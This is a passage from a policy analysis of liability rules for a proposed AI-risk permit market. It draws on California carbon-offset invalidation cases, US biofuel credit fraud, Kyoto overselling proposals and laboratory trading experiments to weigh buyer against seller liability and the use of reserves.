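The permits should come from the years in which the risk occurs. The developer would surrender 200 of this year's permits, 100 of next year's and so on. If all 400 came from this year's cap, other models would have too little room now and too much later. The regulator would therefore have to issue some permits for future years in advance, and decide how many years to count.

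A true-up for published weights could also be much larger. If new evidence doubles the risk in every year, the developer needs another 400 permits and can't reduce the number by withdrawing the model. The developer therefore needs a larger deposit than one that controls its model. If the deposit runs out and the developer has closed, the remaining permits have to come from a reserve or from other developers.

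## Making buyers replace permits: the invalidation of carbon offsets and fuel credits

If A cannot find the 150 permits, the regulator could take them from B, the buyer of A's spare permits. Under a rule like this in California, a firm that used a carbon offset credit must replace the credit if the state invalidates it, even if the firm did nothing wrong. The United States has a similar rule for biofuel credits. But both rules cover only credits, and A sold B allowances.

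### How California invalidates a credit

Section 95985 of California's carbon market rules, as amended in 2026 by the California Air Resources Board's *Final Regulation Order*, gives the board three grounds for invalidating a credit. The board can do so if the project overstated its reductions by more than 5%, if the project broke an environmental, health or safety law while earning the credits, or if another programme issued credits for the same reductions.

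To check for overstatement, CARB works out what the project really achieved and applies this test:

if credits issued > actual reductions × 1.05, then overstatement = credits issued − actual reductions

Suppose a project received 150 credits. If it achieved 143 units of reduction, the limit is 150.15 and all the credits stand. If it achieved 142, the limit is 149.1 and CARB invalidates 8 credits. Unlike the deductible for under-reported emissions, this rule counts the whole error once it passes 5%. At $1 million a permit, a dispute over whether the figure was 143 or 142 would be worth $8 million, so a permit regulator would do better to use the deductible.

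CARB can use a protocol, the official method for calculating a project's reductions, to decide what the project achieved. Credits can therefore remain valid when the protocol was too generous, even after it is updated. Buyers do bear the risk that a project was badly run, but they do not lose credits when a forest burns and releases its carbon, because a separate buffer account covers that loss.

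As soon as CARB makes an initial finding, it blocks transfers of every credit from the project report in question. It notifies the project's operator and the firms that hold or have used the credits, who all have 25 days to respond. Once CARB has all the information, its Executive Officer has 30 days to decide.

If the decision is to invalidate, CARB takes credits from the accounts of firms that still hold them and orders firms that have used them to supply replacements. When only part of a batch is bad, CARB divides the loss among everyone who bought from it. Washington State has a nearly identical procedure for its own carbon market, and the Washington Administrative Code's *Invalidation of ecology offset credits* gives the formula:

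credits to replace = (credits the firm used ÷ credits issued) × overstatement

Suppose the project had achieved only 90 units of reduction, and B had used 100 of the 150 credits and C the other 50. The overstatement is 60, so B replaces 100 ÷ 150 × 60 = 40 credits and C replaces 20. If C had not yet used its credits, the regulator would remove 20 of them from C's account.

A firm has six months to replace the invalidated credits it used with other credits or allowances. Each one it fails to replace is a separate violation. CARB turns to the project's operator only if the firm has gone out of business, and the operator then also has six months. A company that takes over the operator inherits the duty. So a buyer that is still in business must replace the credits even when the operator caused the problem and has plenty of money. The buyer can recover its loss only if the purchase contract entitles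 it to.

California has an exception for older forest credits. If CARB invalidates a used forest credit that it issued before July 2014, the forest's owner has to replace it. For later forest credits, the buyer has to replace them.

### How long buyers stay at risk

CARB can normally invalidate a credit for up to eight years after the end of the period in which the project earned it. A project can reduce this to three years by bringing in a second verifier from a different company, with none of the same staff. For projects that destroy refrigerants and similar gases, the second verifier repeats the original check. For most other types, it checks a later report, and a favourable result shortens the limit for up to three earlier periods.

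Under the 2026 amendments, the three years start on the day CARB issues the credits. Under the previous text, reproduced on the legal website Justia, they started at the end of the reporting period, so buyers now stay at risk slightly longer.

A shorter limit can leave credits valid even though the project broke the rules, as happened at Scenic View Dairy in Michigan. The dairy earned credits by capturing methane from manure, but it also spread more manure on its fields than its permit allowed. According to the *Final Determination* (2020) by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the breach ran through the project's first three reporting periods, all subject to the three-year limit. CARB learned of it on 23 April 2019. By then the limit had passed for the first two periods, the second by less than three months, so all 36,687 credits from those periods remained valid.

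CARB invalidated 18,867 of the 20,421 credits from the third period on 30 January 2020, a day before the time limit for invalidation expired. Firms had already used all of them and had to find replacements. A permit law should pause the time limit when an investigation opens, so that nobody can escape invalidation by delaying the investigation.

A second check is still a useful idea for a permit market. B might pay another evaluator to examine a project if that reduced its own exposure from eight years to three. The regulator would have to require the evaluator to repeat the original assessment, because a good result this year is weak evidence of whether the project worked two years ago. If a fault was discovered after the limit, the public would bear the extra risk unless a reserve covered it.

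### Six investigations in thirteen years

The biggest case involved an incinerator in El Dorado, Arkansas, where Clean Harbors destroyed old refrigerants and foam-blowing gases that warm the climate. On 2 February 2012 the company received a federal inspection report about possible breaches of hazardous waste law, according to O'Brien and Kempf (2014). It had been treating a salty by-product as non-hazardous and supplying it for oil and gas production. It sent the last such shipment on 3 February.

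CARB treated those two days as a breach. On 29 May 2014 it froze 4.3 million credits while it investigated (Gonzalez, 2014, *Despite Market Outcry, California Voids Some Carbon Offsets*). Carbon Pulse's *California clears livestock methane project in latest offset probe* reports that this was over half of all the credits CARB had issued by then. In October CARB proposed to invalidate 231,154 credits from two projects. In November it left one project's 142,199 credits valid because the incinerator had begun destroying that project's gases about four hours after the last improper shipment. It invalidated the other 88,955, although it accepted that the reductions behind them were "real, quantified, and verified".

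O'Brien and Kempf objected that both the company and the state had believed the disposal method was legal, and that hardly any complex plant complies perfectly with every rule. At the time, CARB could invalidate a whole reporting period's credits over a one-day breach. For most project types, it now invalidates only the credits earned during the breach.

All the later cases concerned dairies that captured methane:

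| Case | Decision | Credits frozen or investigated | Credits invalidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Harbors, Arkansas | 2014 | 4.3 million | 88,955 |
| Bos Dairy, Indiana | 2016 | 15,070 | 0 |
| Scenic View Dairy, Michigan | 2020 | 36,118 | 18,867 |
| Central Sands Dairy, Wisconsin | 2020 | 15,002 | 4,896 |
| Dairyland Farm, Wisconsin | 2021 | 30,811 | 466 |
| Central Sands Dairy, second case | 2023 | 13,040 | 13,040 |

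In the first case at Central Sands, Wisconsin's environment department found too much ammonia in the groundwater. The project's representative argued that neither a court nor the dairy had confirmed any violation, and the department agreed that its claims "remain allegations". The California Air Resources Board relied on the water samples in its *Final Determination* (2020) and invalidated a third of the credits, including some that firms had already used. A permit regulator would also have to act on evidence that falls short of proof in court, so buyers would need a proper chance to challenge it.

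The ammonia problem persisted, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) later invalidated a full year of the dairy's credits. No buyer lost anything, because the credits had never left CARB's own account, as its *Final Determination* (2023) notes.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB, 2021) investigated credits from Dairyland Farm, some of which firms had already used to cover emissions. Carbon Pulse's *California initially foresaw substantially longer non-compliance period* (2021) reports that CARB at first thought the breach had lasted much longer than it eventually decided, and that the developer argued the longer period would cost it more than $600,000. The table's figure of 466 is CARB's running total minus the other dairy cases.

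That total was 126,224 credits in July 2026, or 0.04% of the roughly 290 million issued, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report* (2026). The Environmental Defense Fund's *California’s experience with buyer liability* gave a higher share in 2020, 107,822 of 35 million credits, or 0.3%. Its 35 million seems to leave out forest credits, even those for which buyers are liable. Without forest credits, the 2026 share is about 0.2%.

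A low rate of invalidation does not prove that the credits were sound. The California Air Resources Board's *Offset Credit Invalidation* lists the six investigations, all of which concerned breaches of law. CARB has never invalidated a credit because a project overstated its reductions, perhaps because projects report accurately or perhaps because CARB seldom detects overstatement. Either way, California has almost no experience with credits for reductions that never happened, which is the failure that would matter most in a market for catastrophic risk.

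A permit regulator should be reluctant to invalidate credits for unrelated breaches of law. Suppose the DNA screening A paid for did reduce risk by 150 units, but the screening firm disposed of its chemical waste illegally. Cancelling the credits would make B supply another 150 permits even though nobody had exceeded the cap. California has its rule because it does not want to reward projects that cut carbon by polluting rivers or groundwater. Fining the firm that broke the law would serve that purpose without taking permits from B.

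### What the risk cost buyers

Some sellers of Californian offsets agree to replace any credit that CARB invalidates. *Invalidation Risk Still Shadows California Offsets Market* (Gonzalez 2015) reports that these credits sold for 12–13% more than others, although few traders had reported their prices. CARB had by then invalidated 88,955 of roughly 19.5 million credits, so the average loss on a $10 credit was about five cents, compared with a premium of $1.20 to $1.30.

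Buyers had good reasons to pay more than the average loss. CARB could invalidate a credit for up to eight years and the market was only two years old, so more invalidations could follow. A buyer might also have to replace a cheap offset with a more expensive allowance. A freeze can hurt even the owner of a valid credit. In the Clean Harbors case, CARB froze about 48 credits for each one it invalidated, and the freeze lasted past that year's surrender deadline in early November. Firms could have used up to 11.6 million offsets for that deadline but surrendered only 1.7 million, which Gonzalez attributes largely to the invalidation risk and a shortage of credits.

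Buyers could also insure themselves. Parhelion Underwriting sold a policy that paid the cost of replacing an invalidated credit, and its chief executive said demand had been strong since the Clean Harbors case. JG Boswell, a farming company, avoided offsets altogether because it decided that even those with a seller's guarantee were not enough cheaper than allowances to justify the risk. Clean Harbors reportedly stopped working on Californian offsets.

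The damage seems to have faded. The Environmental Defense Fund reported that offsets covered about 4.5% of firms' obligations in 2013–2014 and 6.4% in 2015–2017, when the legal limit was 8%. It also found that overall offset prices stayed stable through the first three investigations. The group was arguing for buyer liability in international aviation, so it had an interest in showing that the rule worked, but the rise in use suggests that firms learned to manage the risk.

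An AI developer would find it harder to protect itself against invalidation. A Californian firm can buy offsets from dozens of projects, so it loses little if one batch is invalidated. B bought all its extra permits from A, and they cover a third of its risk. B could pay A 12% more for a guarantee, which would add $18 million to the $150 million price of the permits, but the guarantee would be worthless if A went bankrupt. An insurer could pay B $150 million in cash, but B would still have to find someone with permits to sell.

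A freeze would be even worse in a market this small. If the regulator froze the 150 permits a month before the surrender date, B would miss the deadline through no fault of its own. The regulator should let B surrender frozen permits on time and replace them later if they prove invalid.

### Fraud in the market for fuel credits

Buyers of American biofuel credits have faced a different problem, sellers who made up the credits. Producers are supposed to create these credits, the kind that Philadelphia Energy Solutions owed, when they make biofuel.

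Around 2010 and 2011, three small companies, Clean Green Fuel in Maryland and Absolute Fuels and Green Diesel in Texas, sold roughly 140 million credits for biodiesel they never produced. Clean Green's owner, Rodney Hailey, took in about $9 million and was sentenced to more than 12 years in prison. Refiners had already used many of the credits. EPA made them buy replacements and pay penalties, because an invalid credit did not count under its rules even if the refiner had bought it in good faith.

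Refiners had to replace invalid fuel credits they had bought, a rule the industry called "buyer beware". They became wary of small producers they did not know, including honest ones. A small AI developer could have the same difficulty selling spare permits, because buyers would prefer a large seller that could afford to compensate them, even if the small developer had estimated its risk more carefully.

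In 2014 EPA introduced a voluntary quality assurance programme. An independent auditor checks that a producer's plant exists, that it can make the fuel the producer claims and that the records match. A refiner that buys audited credits has a defence against penalties if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that they were invalid. The producer must still replace the invalid credits, and the refiner must do so if the producer fails. For fuel from 2013 and 2014, EPA also offered a stricter option that made the auditor responsible for replacements, up to a limit.

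The EU's highest court made a similar distinction in the case of Nordzucker, the sugar company that had to supply missing allowances but did not have to pay the automatic fine. B should have at least this much protection. It might have to replace permits, but it should not pay a penalty for relying on a declaration that an approved evaluator had checked.

An audit works well against invented fuel because an inspector can visit the plant. It would help B less, because an evaluator had already examined A's models and approved the estimate of 250 units. A second audit would protect B only if it found something the first had missed.

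### When A sold credits

California's rule works fairly well in the credit version of the example. The DNA screening achieved nothing, so the overstatement is 150. B used all the credits, so it has to replace 150 ÷ 150 × 150 = 150 of them.

Before spending $150 million, B could have hired someone to place test orders with the DNA firms and see whether the firms refused them. It would also have six months to find replacements or restrict its own models.

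It still seems odd here that California's regulator would turn to A only if B had closed, since A arranged the screening and received B's money. The US fuel programme turns first to the producer of audited credits, which gives the party closest to the mistake a stronger reason to avoid it.

### When A sold allowances

In the main example, A sold B 150 allowances instead. If the regulator cancels them, B has to replace them even though it declared its own risk correctly. Next year B will need 450 permits for its current models and another 150 as replacements, but it will receive only 300.

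The regulator would first have to decide which of A's allowances to cancel. All 400 are identical, so any rule for choosing would be arbitrary. At least three are possible:

| Rule for choosing the bad allowances | Permits A owes | Permits B owes |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel those A sold | 0 | 150 |
| Spread the shortfall over all 400 | 93.75 | 56.25 |
| Cancel those A surrendered | 150 | 0 |

The middle row uses California's formula, with A's whole allocation as the batch. The facts are the same in each case, so whether B owes 150 permits or none depends only on the rule. With credits, the regulator can settle the matter by investigating the project, but if it investigated an allowance, it would learn only who had owned it.

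Repeated trading complicates even the ownership record. If A had bought 50 permits from C before selling 150 to B, the regulator would need to know whether any of C's permits went to B. If B then resold the permits to a fourth developer, that developer would owe replacements because of an error by a company it had never dealt with. The regulator could trace each permit by its serial number, but traders would have to do the same before every purchase.

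Tracing would also split the market. Buyers would pay less for permits once held by a developer they distrusted, so A's, B's and C's permits would trade at three different prices. Exchanges work best when every unit is interchangeable. A market with three developers already has few traders, and dividing its permits into three kinds would leave even fewer for each.

Buyer liability also does not cover the whole shortfall when a developer owes more permits than it sold, and California does not apply it to allowances. When a firm under-reports its emissions, CARB holds that firm responsible for the shortfall under section 95858 and does not invalidate any allowances it has sold. CARB's July 2026 figures cover about 6 billion allowances in the linked California and Québec market, none of which the regulators had invalidated.

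A permit regulator could follow the same division but make an exception for buyers that took part in the deception. If A and B had the same owner, A could understate its risk to free up permits to sell to B, then close before the evaluator found out. The regulator should be able to recover the 150 permits from B in that case, or whenever it can prove that B knew A's declaration was false. B's liability would depend on what it knew when it bought the permits, so the regulator would not need to trace them through the market.

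## Whether buyers or sellers should be liable: theory and laboratory experiments

California makes buyers replace faulty credits but not faulty allowances. Governments considered applying such a rule to allowances when negotiating how countries could trade emission quotas under the Kyoto Protocol. A country could sell permits early in the 2008 to 2012 period, then need them itself at the end. Negotiators called this overselling. A country might do it deliberately for the money, or by mistake because it had to sell before it knew its total emissions. If A's declaration was honest, it oversold to B by mistake.

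Nordhaus, Danish and colleagues (2000), in *International Emissions Trading Rules as a Compliance Tool*, reviewed the proposed remedies for overselling. Under seller liability, a buyer could use its permits whatever the seller did. Three other proposals put some or all of the loss on buyers, and the harshest would have cancelled every permit an overselling country had sold, even if it had oversold by only a few. The argument was that an overseller might earn more from its sales than it lost in penalties, while a buyer could only lose from cancelled permits and would therefore choose its sellers carefully. Nordhaus and colleagues thought this could work well against overselling but would severely harm the market. The governments chose seller liability in 2001.

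### When buyer liability would help

Kerr (1998), in *Enforcing Compliance*, gives two conditions for buyer liability to be worthwhile. Buyers must be better than the regulator at monitoring sellers or at responding to what they find. They must also be willing to bear some risk, or they will give up many sound trades. If both conditions hold, buyers in effect enforce the rules for the regulator. They will avoid unreliable sellers, pay less for doubtful permits and sue sellers that let them down. Reliable sellers will publish more about themselves to get a better price.

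Kerr doubted that trading between industrialised countries would meet these conditions. An international body could do any monitoring that a buyer could, perhaps more cheaply, because separate buyers would repeat each other's work. Buyers would also have to hold spare permits or buy insurance against failures they could not prevent, and they would bear those costs even on good trades.

Interchangeable permits make this worse. Under Kyoto, the validity of a country's permits would have depended on its total emissions. Suppose a Japanese firm bought permits from a well-run Polish power station. If other Polish firms then pushed Poland over its limit, the Japanese firm could lose its permits even though its own seller had kept its promises. Kerr compares this to joint and several liability, which lets a court make any one of several parties pay for the whole harm. Because one seller's fault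 burdens every buyer, no buyer can avoid the risk by choosing carefully.

An AI developer with several models is in the same position as a country with several power stations. B might test A's chatbot thoroughly, find it as safe as A declared, and still lose 150 permits because of a model that A uses only internally.

Kerr favoured buyer liability for credits from projects in countries without caps. The buyer often helps to pay for the project and may help to run it, so it can see whether the reductions are real. If it isn't liable, it may prefer to help the seller exaggerate them. The same reasoning would justify making B liable for credits from a DNA-screening scheme that B had helped to set up, but not for allowances bought from a rival whose laboratories it can't enter.

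### Which buyers would lose their permits

If a seller has several buyers, the regulator has to divide the loss among them. It can cancel the most recent sales first until it has recovered the shortfall ("last in, first out"), or it can reduce the value of every permit the seller sold by the same percentage.

Suppose A sells 100 permits to B in January and 50 to a fourth developer, D, in October, and the evaluator later finds that A is 70 permits short. Under "last in, first out", D loses all 50 of its permits and B loses 20. Under an equal percentage reduction, B loses about 47 and D about 23.

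Zhang (2000), in *Using emissions trading to regulate global greenhouse gas emissions*, prefers "last in, first out". This method disturbs fewer trades and places the loss on those who bought after the seller's difficulties became visible. That makes sense for emissions, which build up over five years, but less so if A's declaration was wrong from 1 January, because D may have had no more warning than B. The method would also encourage developers to trade as early in the year as possible, when they knew least about each other's models.

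Zhang also describes a "traffic light" rule, which Nordhaus and colleagues call a trigger. Buyers are safe until an official review raises doubts about the seller, and anyone who buys from that seller afterwards does so at their own risk. This is fairer, because buyers know about the risk before they pay. But Nordhaus and colleagues expected a country's emissions data to take two or three years to arrive, and by then the country could have sold most of its permits.

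AI incidents can be discovered much faster, although those in Anthropic's records went unnoticed for months. A regulator could use the rule when reviewing A's models takes longer than the regulator can reasonably suspend A's trading. A could then keep selling, but only to buyers that accepted the risk.

Cancelling permits can also push the buyer into default, and then anyone who bought permits from that buyer. Nordhaus and colleagues thought a long chain of defaults unlikely, because a country that has to buy permits rarely sells many of its own. That would probably be true of AI developers too. The more likely danger is that A and B would both try to buy permits from C at once.

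### The case for buyer liability under a weak regulator

Raustiala and Keohane (2009) argue in *Toward a Post-Kyoto Climate Change Architecture* that seller liability can't work between countries, because nobody can punish a powerful country that oversells. Such a country can leave the treaty or negotiate a looser target for the next period to cancel out the penalty. By contrast, they expected most buyers to be firms in democracies with reliable courts, where governments could make them replace bad permits.

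They modelled their scheme on the bond market. Each year, assessors would compare a country's emissions with its cap and, if it had oversold, reduce the value of all its permits by the same percentage. Agencies would rate the permits in advance, as they rate bonds, and buyers would pay less for low-rated ones or buy extra. A buyer that needed 150 permits and expected them to be worth 80% of face value would buy 188.

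A market can work even when different sellers' permits trade at different prices. Nordhaus and colleagues point out that traders already handle bonds of varying quality and many grades of crude oil. The main cost is finding out how large each seller's discount should be. B also couldn't buy 188 permits from A, because A had only 150 to spare.

Raustiala and Keohane's best argument is that buyer liability gives sellers a reason to admit inspectors, because buyers will pay less for permits from a seller that keeps inspectors out. Under seller liability, a seller has a reason to obstruct inspectors, since it is liable for any violation they find. Access is one of the hardest problems in estimating AI risk, so a rule that made developers want inspections would be valuable.

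The incentive works only if the seller expects to earn a lot from selling permits for many years. A's main business is AI, and it sells permits only when it has some to spare. If it expects to need all its permits next year, or thinks the next two years will decide which company leads the industry, it has little reason to protect its reputation as a permit seller.

The scheme also requires governments to be firm with buyers. Raustiala and Keohane acknowledge that a government might rescue firms that had bought bad permits, much as governments rescue banks, and they say this is probably the scheme's most serious weakness. An AI regulator would face similar pressure, because B's customers would object to losing services over another company's mistake.

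Within one country, the case for buyer liability is much weaker. Zhang thinks seller liability works well where enforcement is strong, and gives the US market for sulphur dioxide permits as an example. Raustiala and Keohane cite 100% compliance there in 2006. A national AI regulator could likewise fine A, keep its deposit or restrict its models.

Their argument becomes relevant again if developers trade permits across borders. If A's government refused to collect the 150 permits, B's government could collect only from B. B's government could reasonably warn developers in advance that they buy permits from A's country at their own risk, but it would still need a credible estimate of the risk from A's models, and A's government might not let evaluators in.

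Even where enforcement is weak, a permanent reserve may be a better remedy. It makes each country hold back part of its own permits for the whole period. *Liability rules for international trading of greenhouse gas emissions quotas* (Haites and Missfeldt, 2001) compared the Kyoto proposals in a simple model of the world market. High penalties were enough to prevent overselling if governments enforced them effectively. When penalties were weak, the permanent reserve was the best proposal, because it ensured that sellers complied at a cost close to that of a competitive market.

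Haites and Missfeldt found that two other measures helped at little or no cost, though neither was sufficient alone. One was to restrict trading to countries that met certain requirements. The other was to make countries surrender permits every year. An AI regulator could use both. For example, it could let developers sell permits only if they keep proper incident records and give evaluators full access.

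### What students did in laboratory markets

Economists have tested liability rules by paying students to trade imaginary permits. *Emissions Trading Experiments* (Kusakawa and Saijo, 2002) reports 18 sessions held in Japan in 2001 with 90 students. Ten students at a time represented countries such as Japan, Russia and the United States. They traded permits and decided how much to invest in cutting emissions over five simulated years, which took two and a half hours. Their pay depended on how well they did.

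Kusakawa and Saijo compared three rules. Under seller liability, players sold permits that were valid whatever happened later. Under the other two, they sold promises to deliver permits at the end. A "country-first" rule made sellers deliver the promised permits before covering their own emissions. A "Kyoto-first" rule let them cover their own emissions first and deliver whatever was left. The developers' figures show the difference. A has 400 permits, a revised risk of 400 units and a commitment to supply B with 150 permits:

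| Rule | Permits B receives | Permits A has left | Who is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller liability | 150 | 250 | A, by 150 |
| Country-first | 150 | 250 | A, by 150 |
| Kyoto-first | 0 | 400 | B, by 150 |

Country-first counts as buyer liability because a seller can promise more permits than it has. If A had promised 500, its buyers would have received only 400. When a seller doesn't overpromise, the result is the same as under seller liability. Kyoto-first is the rule that resembles taking permits from B to cover A's mistake.

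Players paid a penalty of 250 for each unit of their own emissions that they failed to cover, about 3.7 times the competitive permit price of 67. They paid nothing for breaking a promise to a buyer. Kusakawa and Saijo chose this large difference between the two penalties to see its effect.

Under Kyoto-first, several players sold promises they had no intention of keeping. A would have the same incentive. If permits cost $1 million each, A would receive $150 million from B, deliver nothing and pay no penalty. Under country-first, A would have to deliver the 150 permits and then pay about $560 million for its own shortfall. In the experiment, the price of the worst offenders' promises eventually fell almost to zero, but traders often couldn't tell who was overselling. Some who needed permits stopped relying on the market and made excessive cuts of their own.

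Kyoto-first produced significantly more of these deliberate defaults and significantly smaller gains from trade than country-first. Kusakawa and Saijo found no significant difference in average gains between country-first and seller liability, though results under seller liability varied more. In some sessions, high early prices led players to invest too much in cutting emissions, leaving a surplus of permits. Kusakawa and Saijo suggest in *Liability Experiments* (2002) that seller liability might be the better rule if those failures could be prevented.

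They call the findings tentative. Each rule had only six sessions, and each group of ten students played twice, so the 18 sessions involved nine groups. Defaulting also carried no penalty, which made Kyoto-first look worse than it would have with one. Still, the experiment suggests that if a regulator takes permits from B, it must also make A pay, or developers will have a reason to sell permits they expect to need.

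In an experiment with 170 students in Sydney, Scott, Capon and colleagues (2018) tested whether buyers would protect themselves. Five sellers created carbon credits and sold them to five buyers. Creating credits cost money and sometimes failed, but sellers could sell credits that didn't exist. Each buyer had a 40% chance of being audited and had to pay 450 experimental dollars to replace each bad credit the audit found. Sellers paid no penalty, but buyers learned which sellers had been caught.

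Buyers paid an average of 409 per credit, compared with 450 for a guaranteed credit from an outside seller, but 56% of the credits they bought were bad. If audits found every bad credit, replacements added an average of 0.56 × 0.4 × 450, or about 101, per credit. That raised the average cost to about 510, which is 60 more than the guaranteed credit.

Scott and colleagues then let sellers pay 50 to have a credit verified. The overall share of bad credits stayed at 56%, because buyers made 68% of their purchases in the unverified market, where 70% of credits were bad. Unverified credits sold for 347 and verified ones for 438. A seller could therefore keep all 347 from an invented credit, but at most 238 from a verified one after paying the fee and the cost of creating it.

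In two other versions, a computer programmed to favor verified credits did all the buying, and the share of bad credits fell to 21% and 26%. Those versions also removed the risk that creating a credit would fail, so the computer's buying rule may explain only part of the drop.

Inspections worked better in another laboratory market with buyer liability, where they were free and perfectly accurate. Sellers invested more in making their permits reliable when they could invite inspectors, and uninspected permits usually sold at a substantial discount. No inspection of an AI model is free or perfectly accurate, which is a reason to keep the outside evaluation compulsory rather than rely on buyers to demand it.

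### Can a rival judge the seller's model?

B's engineers would be skilled at monitoring A because they build similar systems and know how they fail. A weakness they find in B's own models may also exist in A's. A regulator may struggle to hire people as good. B can also run its own tests on A's public models, as any customer can. Kerr's objection that buyers would duplicate each other's monitoring matters little when there are only two possible buyers.

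What B lacks is access:

| Evidence | What B can learn as a customer | What an evaluator with full access can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | How it behaves without them or after retraining |
| Test results | Its own results and those A publishes | All of A's results, including unpublished ones |
| Incident data | Public reports | Internal logs and near misses |
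| Internal models | Very little | What they can do and how staff use them |

Customers can lack decisive evidence about a model's risk. A customer testing Claude could not have discovered that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were missing from its contractors' platforms. A customer also could not have found the January incident that Anthropic later discovered in its own transcripts.

A would be reluctant to show B more. Anthropic has already withheld evidence from one of METR's public reports to avoid helping rivals. Giving B a copy of A's weights would hand over A's main product and give thieves another place to steal it from.

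Cross-testing narrows the gap a little. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Such exchanges can reveal problems that a developer's own tests miss, but the tester still doesn't get the other company's incident logs or access to its internal models. B can pass its results to the evaluator, who can combine them with A's private records. The regulator can therefore use B's skills without making B liable for A's mistakes.

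Buyer liability might make B less helpful. Before buying the permits, B would want to know A's true risk. Afterwards, it would lose $150 million if anyone showed that the risk was 400 units, so it would have a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous test result. Under seller liability, B would lose nothing by reporting the result and might gain customers from A. But B might exaggerate the risk, so the evaluator should repeat its tests.

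Kerr's first condition would also hold if buyers could respond to bad sellers better than the regulator can. In a large market, buyers can go to another seller, but B can't because C has no permits to spare. B can still offer A a lower price, ask for a guarantee or restrict its own models. The regulator can stop A from selling permits, demand a larger deposit or restrict the model that is causing the risk.

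The second condition concerns the sound trades that buyers would refuse. Suppose B would earn $200 million by using the 150 permits, which cost $150 million. If there is a 10% chance that B will have to replace them all at $3 million each, the expected cost is $45 million. B's average gain falls from $50 million to $5 million, and it has a one-in-ten chance of losing $400 million. Many companies would refuse that trade. A could lower its price, but a cautious buyer might demand a discount of much more than $45 million. If A were liable instead, it could reduce the risk by testing its model more thoroughly before selling any permits.

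Some buyers may know more than B. A company that owns part of A, or supplies the data centres where A's models run, may see unpublished test results or incident reports. The exception for buyers that know a declaration is false should cover such a company only if it had seen the evidence. If access alone made a buyer liable, companies would refuse to look at A's safety records, and fewer people would check A's work.

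## Making a common reserve pay, and the order in which parties are called on

A may be unable to supply the missing 150 permits, and there are good reasons not to take them from B. The regulator could instead take them from a reserve kept for such cases, or collect them from the whole industry afterwards.

### How a reserve protects the cap

The regulator can fill a reserve by holding back part of the cap, or by issuing the whole cap and taking a levy of permits from every developer. With a cap of 1,000 and a reserve of 100, developers have 900 permits to use either way. A levy is more flexible because the regulator can take more from some developers than from others.

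The permits used to cover a shortfall have to come from inside the cap. If the regulator created 150 new permits instead, the accounts would balance, but developers would still have imposed 1,150 units of risk under a cap of 1,000.

A reserve can also reduce risk in the year of the mistake, which a later surrender can't. If the regulator had kept back 150 permits last year, the developers could have declared only 850 units between them. A's undeclared 150 would have brought the true total to 1,000, still within the cap.

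That protection lasts only for the year in which the permits stay unused. Under an annual cap, the regulator should therefore fill the reserve from each year's permits and let the unused ones expire. If the law instead sets a budget for several years, the regulator can save them.

### California's order of recourse for fuel credits

California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, which is separate from the state's carbon market, already sets an order in which parties are called on. CARB certifies a carbon intensity for each fuel, which is the greenhouse gases it causes per unit of energy over its life cycle. Suppliers earn credits for fuels cleaner than a yearly benchmark and must use credits to cover the deficits they incur for dirtier ones. The certified figure works much like a developer's declared risk, because it is an estimate that a verifier later compares with how the plant actually ran.

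Section 95495 covers credits that turn out to be invalid and deficits that turn out to be too low. Under the text in force since July 2025, in the California Air Resources Board's *Unofficial electronic version of the Low Carbon Fuel Standard Regulation* (2025), CARB can freeze accounts as soon as it makes an initial finding. Firms have 14 days to respond, and CARB has 30 days to decide. It then looks for the credits in this order:

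1. CARB can charge the firm that generated the credits or deficits, or another party that it holds responsible.
2. It can cancel credits from a buffer account.
3. It can remove any remaining invalid credits from firms that hold them or used to hold them.

A firm left with a deficit for a past period has 60 days to buy enough credits to cover it. The order in which parties are called on is almost the reverse of that in California's rule for carbon offsets, which starts with the buyer.

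CARB doesn't take credits from firms that bought them in its clearance market, an exemption dating from 2020, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Authority to Suspend, Revoke, Modify, or Invalidate*. In this market, firms that miss their annual target buy credits that other firms have pledged for sale, and CARB gives each buyer a share in proportion to its deficit. IETA's *California Low Carbon Fuel Standard* (2025) lists a price limit of $200 per credit, adjusted for inflation. The exemption seems fair, since a buyer that takes its share of a common pool can't do much to avoid careless sellers.

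To apply these rules to A's shortfall, suppose the regulator raises the cap to 1,100 permits and puts the extra 100 in a reserve, so the developers' own figures don't change.

| Situation | From A | From the reserve | From B | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A can supply everything | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A can supply only 60 | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| A has closed | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| A has closed, and B bought in the clearance market | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

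B's 50 permits in the third row apply only if A sold B faulty credits. If A sold allowances, there are no invalid permits to remove from B, and 50 units again go uncovered.

Section 95495 gives CARB a lot of discretion over the buffer account, from which it "may choose" to cancel credits. A companion section, the California Code of Regulations' *Generating and Calculating Credits and Deficits*, mentions doing so when the responsible party no longer exists or can't reimburse the programme. A permit law should specify when the regulator must use the reserve, because B can't judge the risk of buying from A without knowing whether the reserve will be used first.

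The 60-day deadline is reasonable for fuel suppliers because credits are plentiful. IETA reports 40.22 million spare credits in early 2025, against 23.48 million deficits in all of 2024. But A would have nobody to buy from, so the clearance market's rules for firms that still can't find enough credits would suit it better. Such a firm has up to five years to make up its shortfall, with 5% annual interest added to the deficit, and can't sell credits to anyone else until it has done so. If A carried a shortfall of 150 permits for the full five years, it would owe about 191.

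The regulator could also lend A the permits from the reserve. A reserve of 150 would cover the shortfall immediately, and A would then supply the permits for next year's reserve, which the regulator would otherwise have withheld from everyone. A would still bear the cost, but it wouldn't have to buy from C at an extortionate price within weeks. The total AI use allowed next year wouldn't shrink either.

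### Filling a reserve from overestimates

The fuel standard has no general levy for its buffer account. CARB can fill the account with credits that firms lost by reporting late, credits left in closed accounts and contributions from carbon-storage projects. When a fuel proves cleaner than its supplier reported, CARB can also add the extra credits the fuel would have earned, which then help cover shortfalls from fuels that prove dirtier than reported.

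With good evaluators, such a reserve would receive as many permits as it gives out, on average. Suppose again that A's estimate has a 3/4 chance of falling from 250 units to 200 and a 1/4 chance of rising to 400. The reserve receives an average of 3/4 × 50 = 37.5 permits from A and gives out an average of 1/4 × 150 = 37.5. It would still need some permits to start with, in case some estimates rose before others fell.

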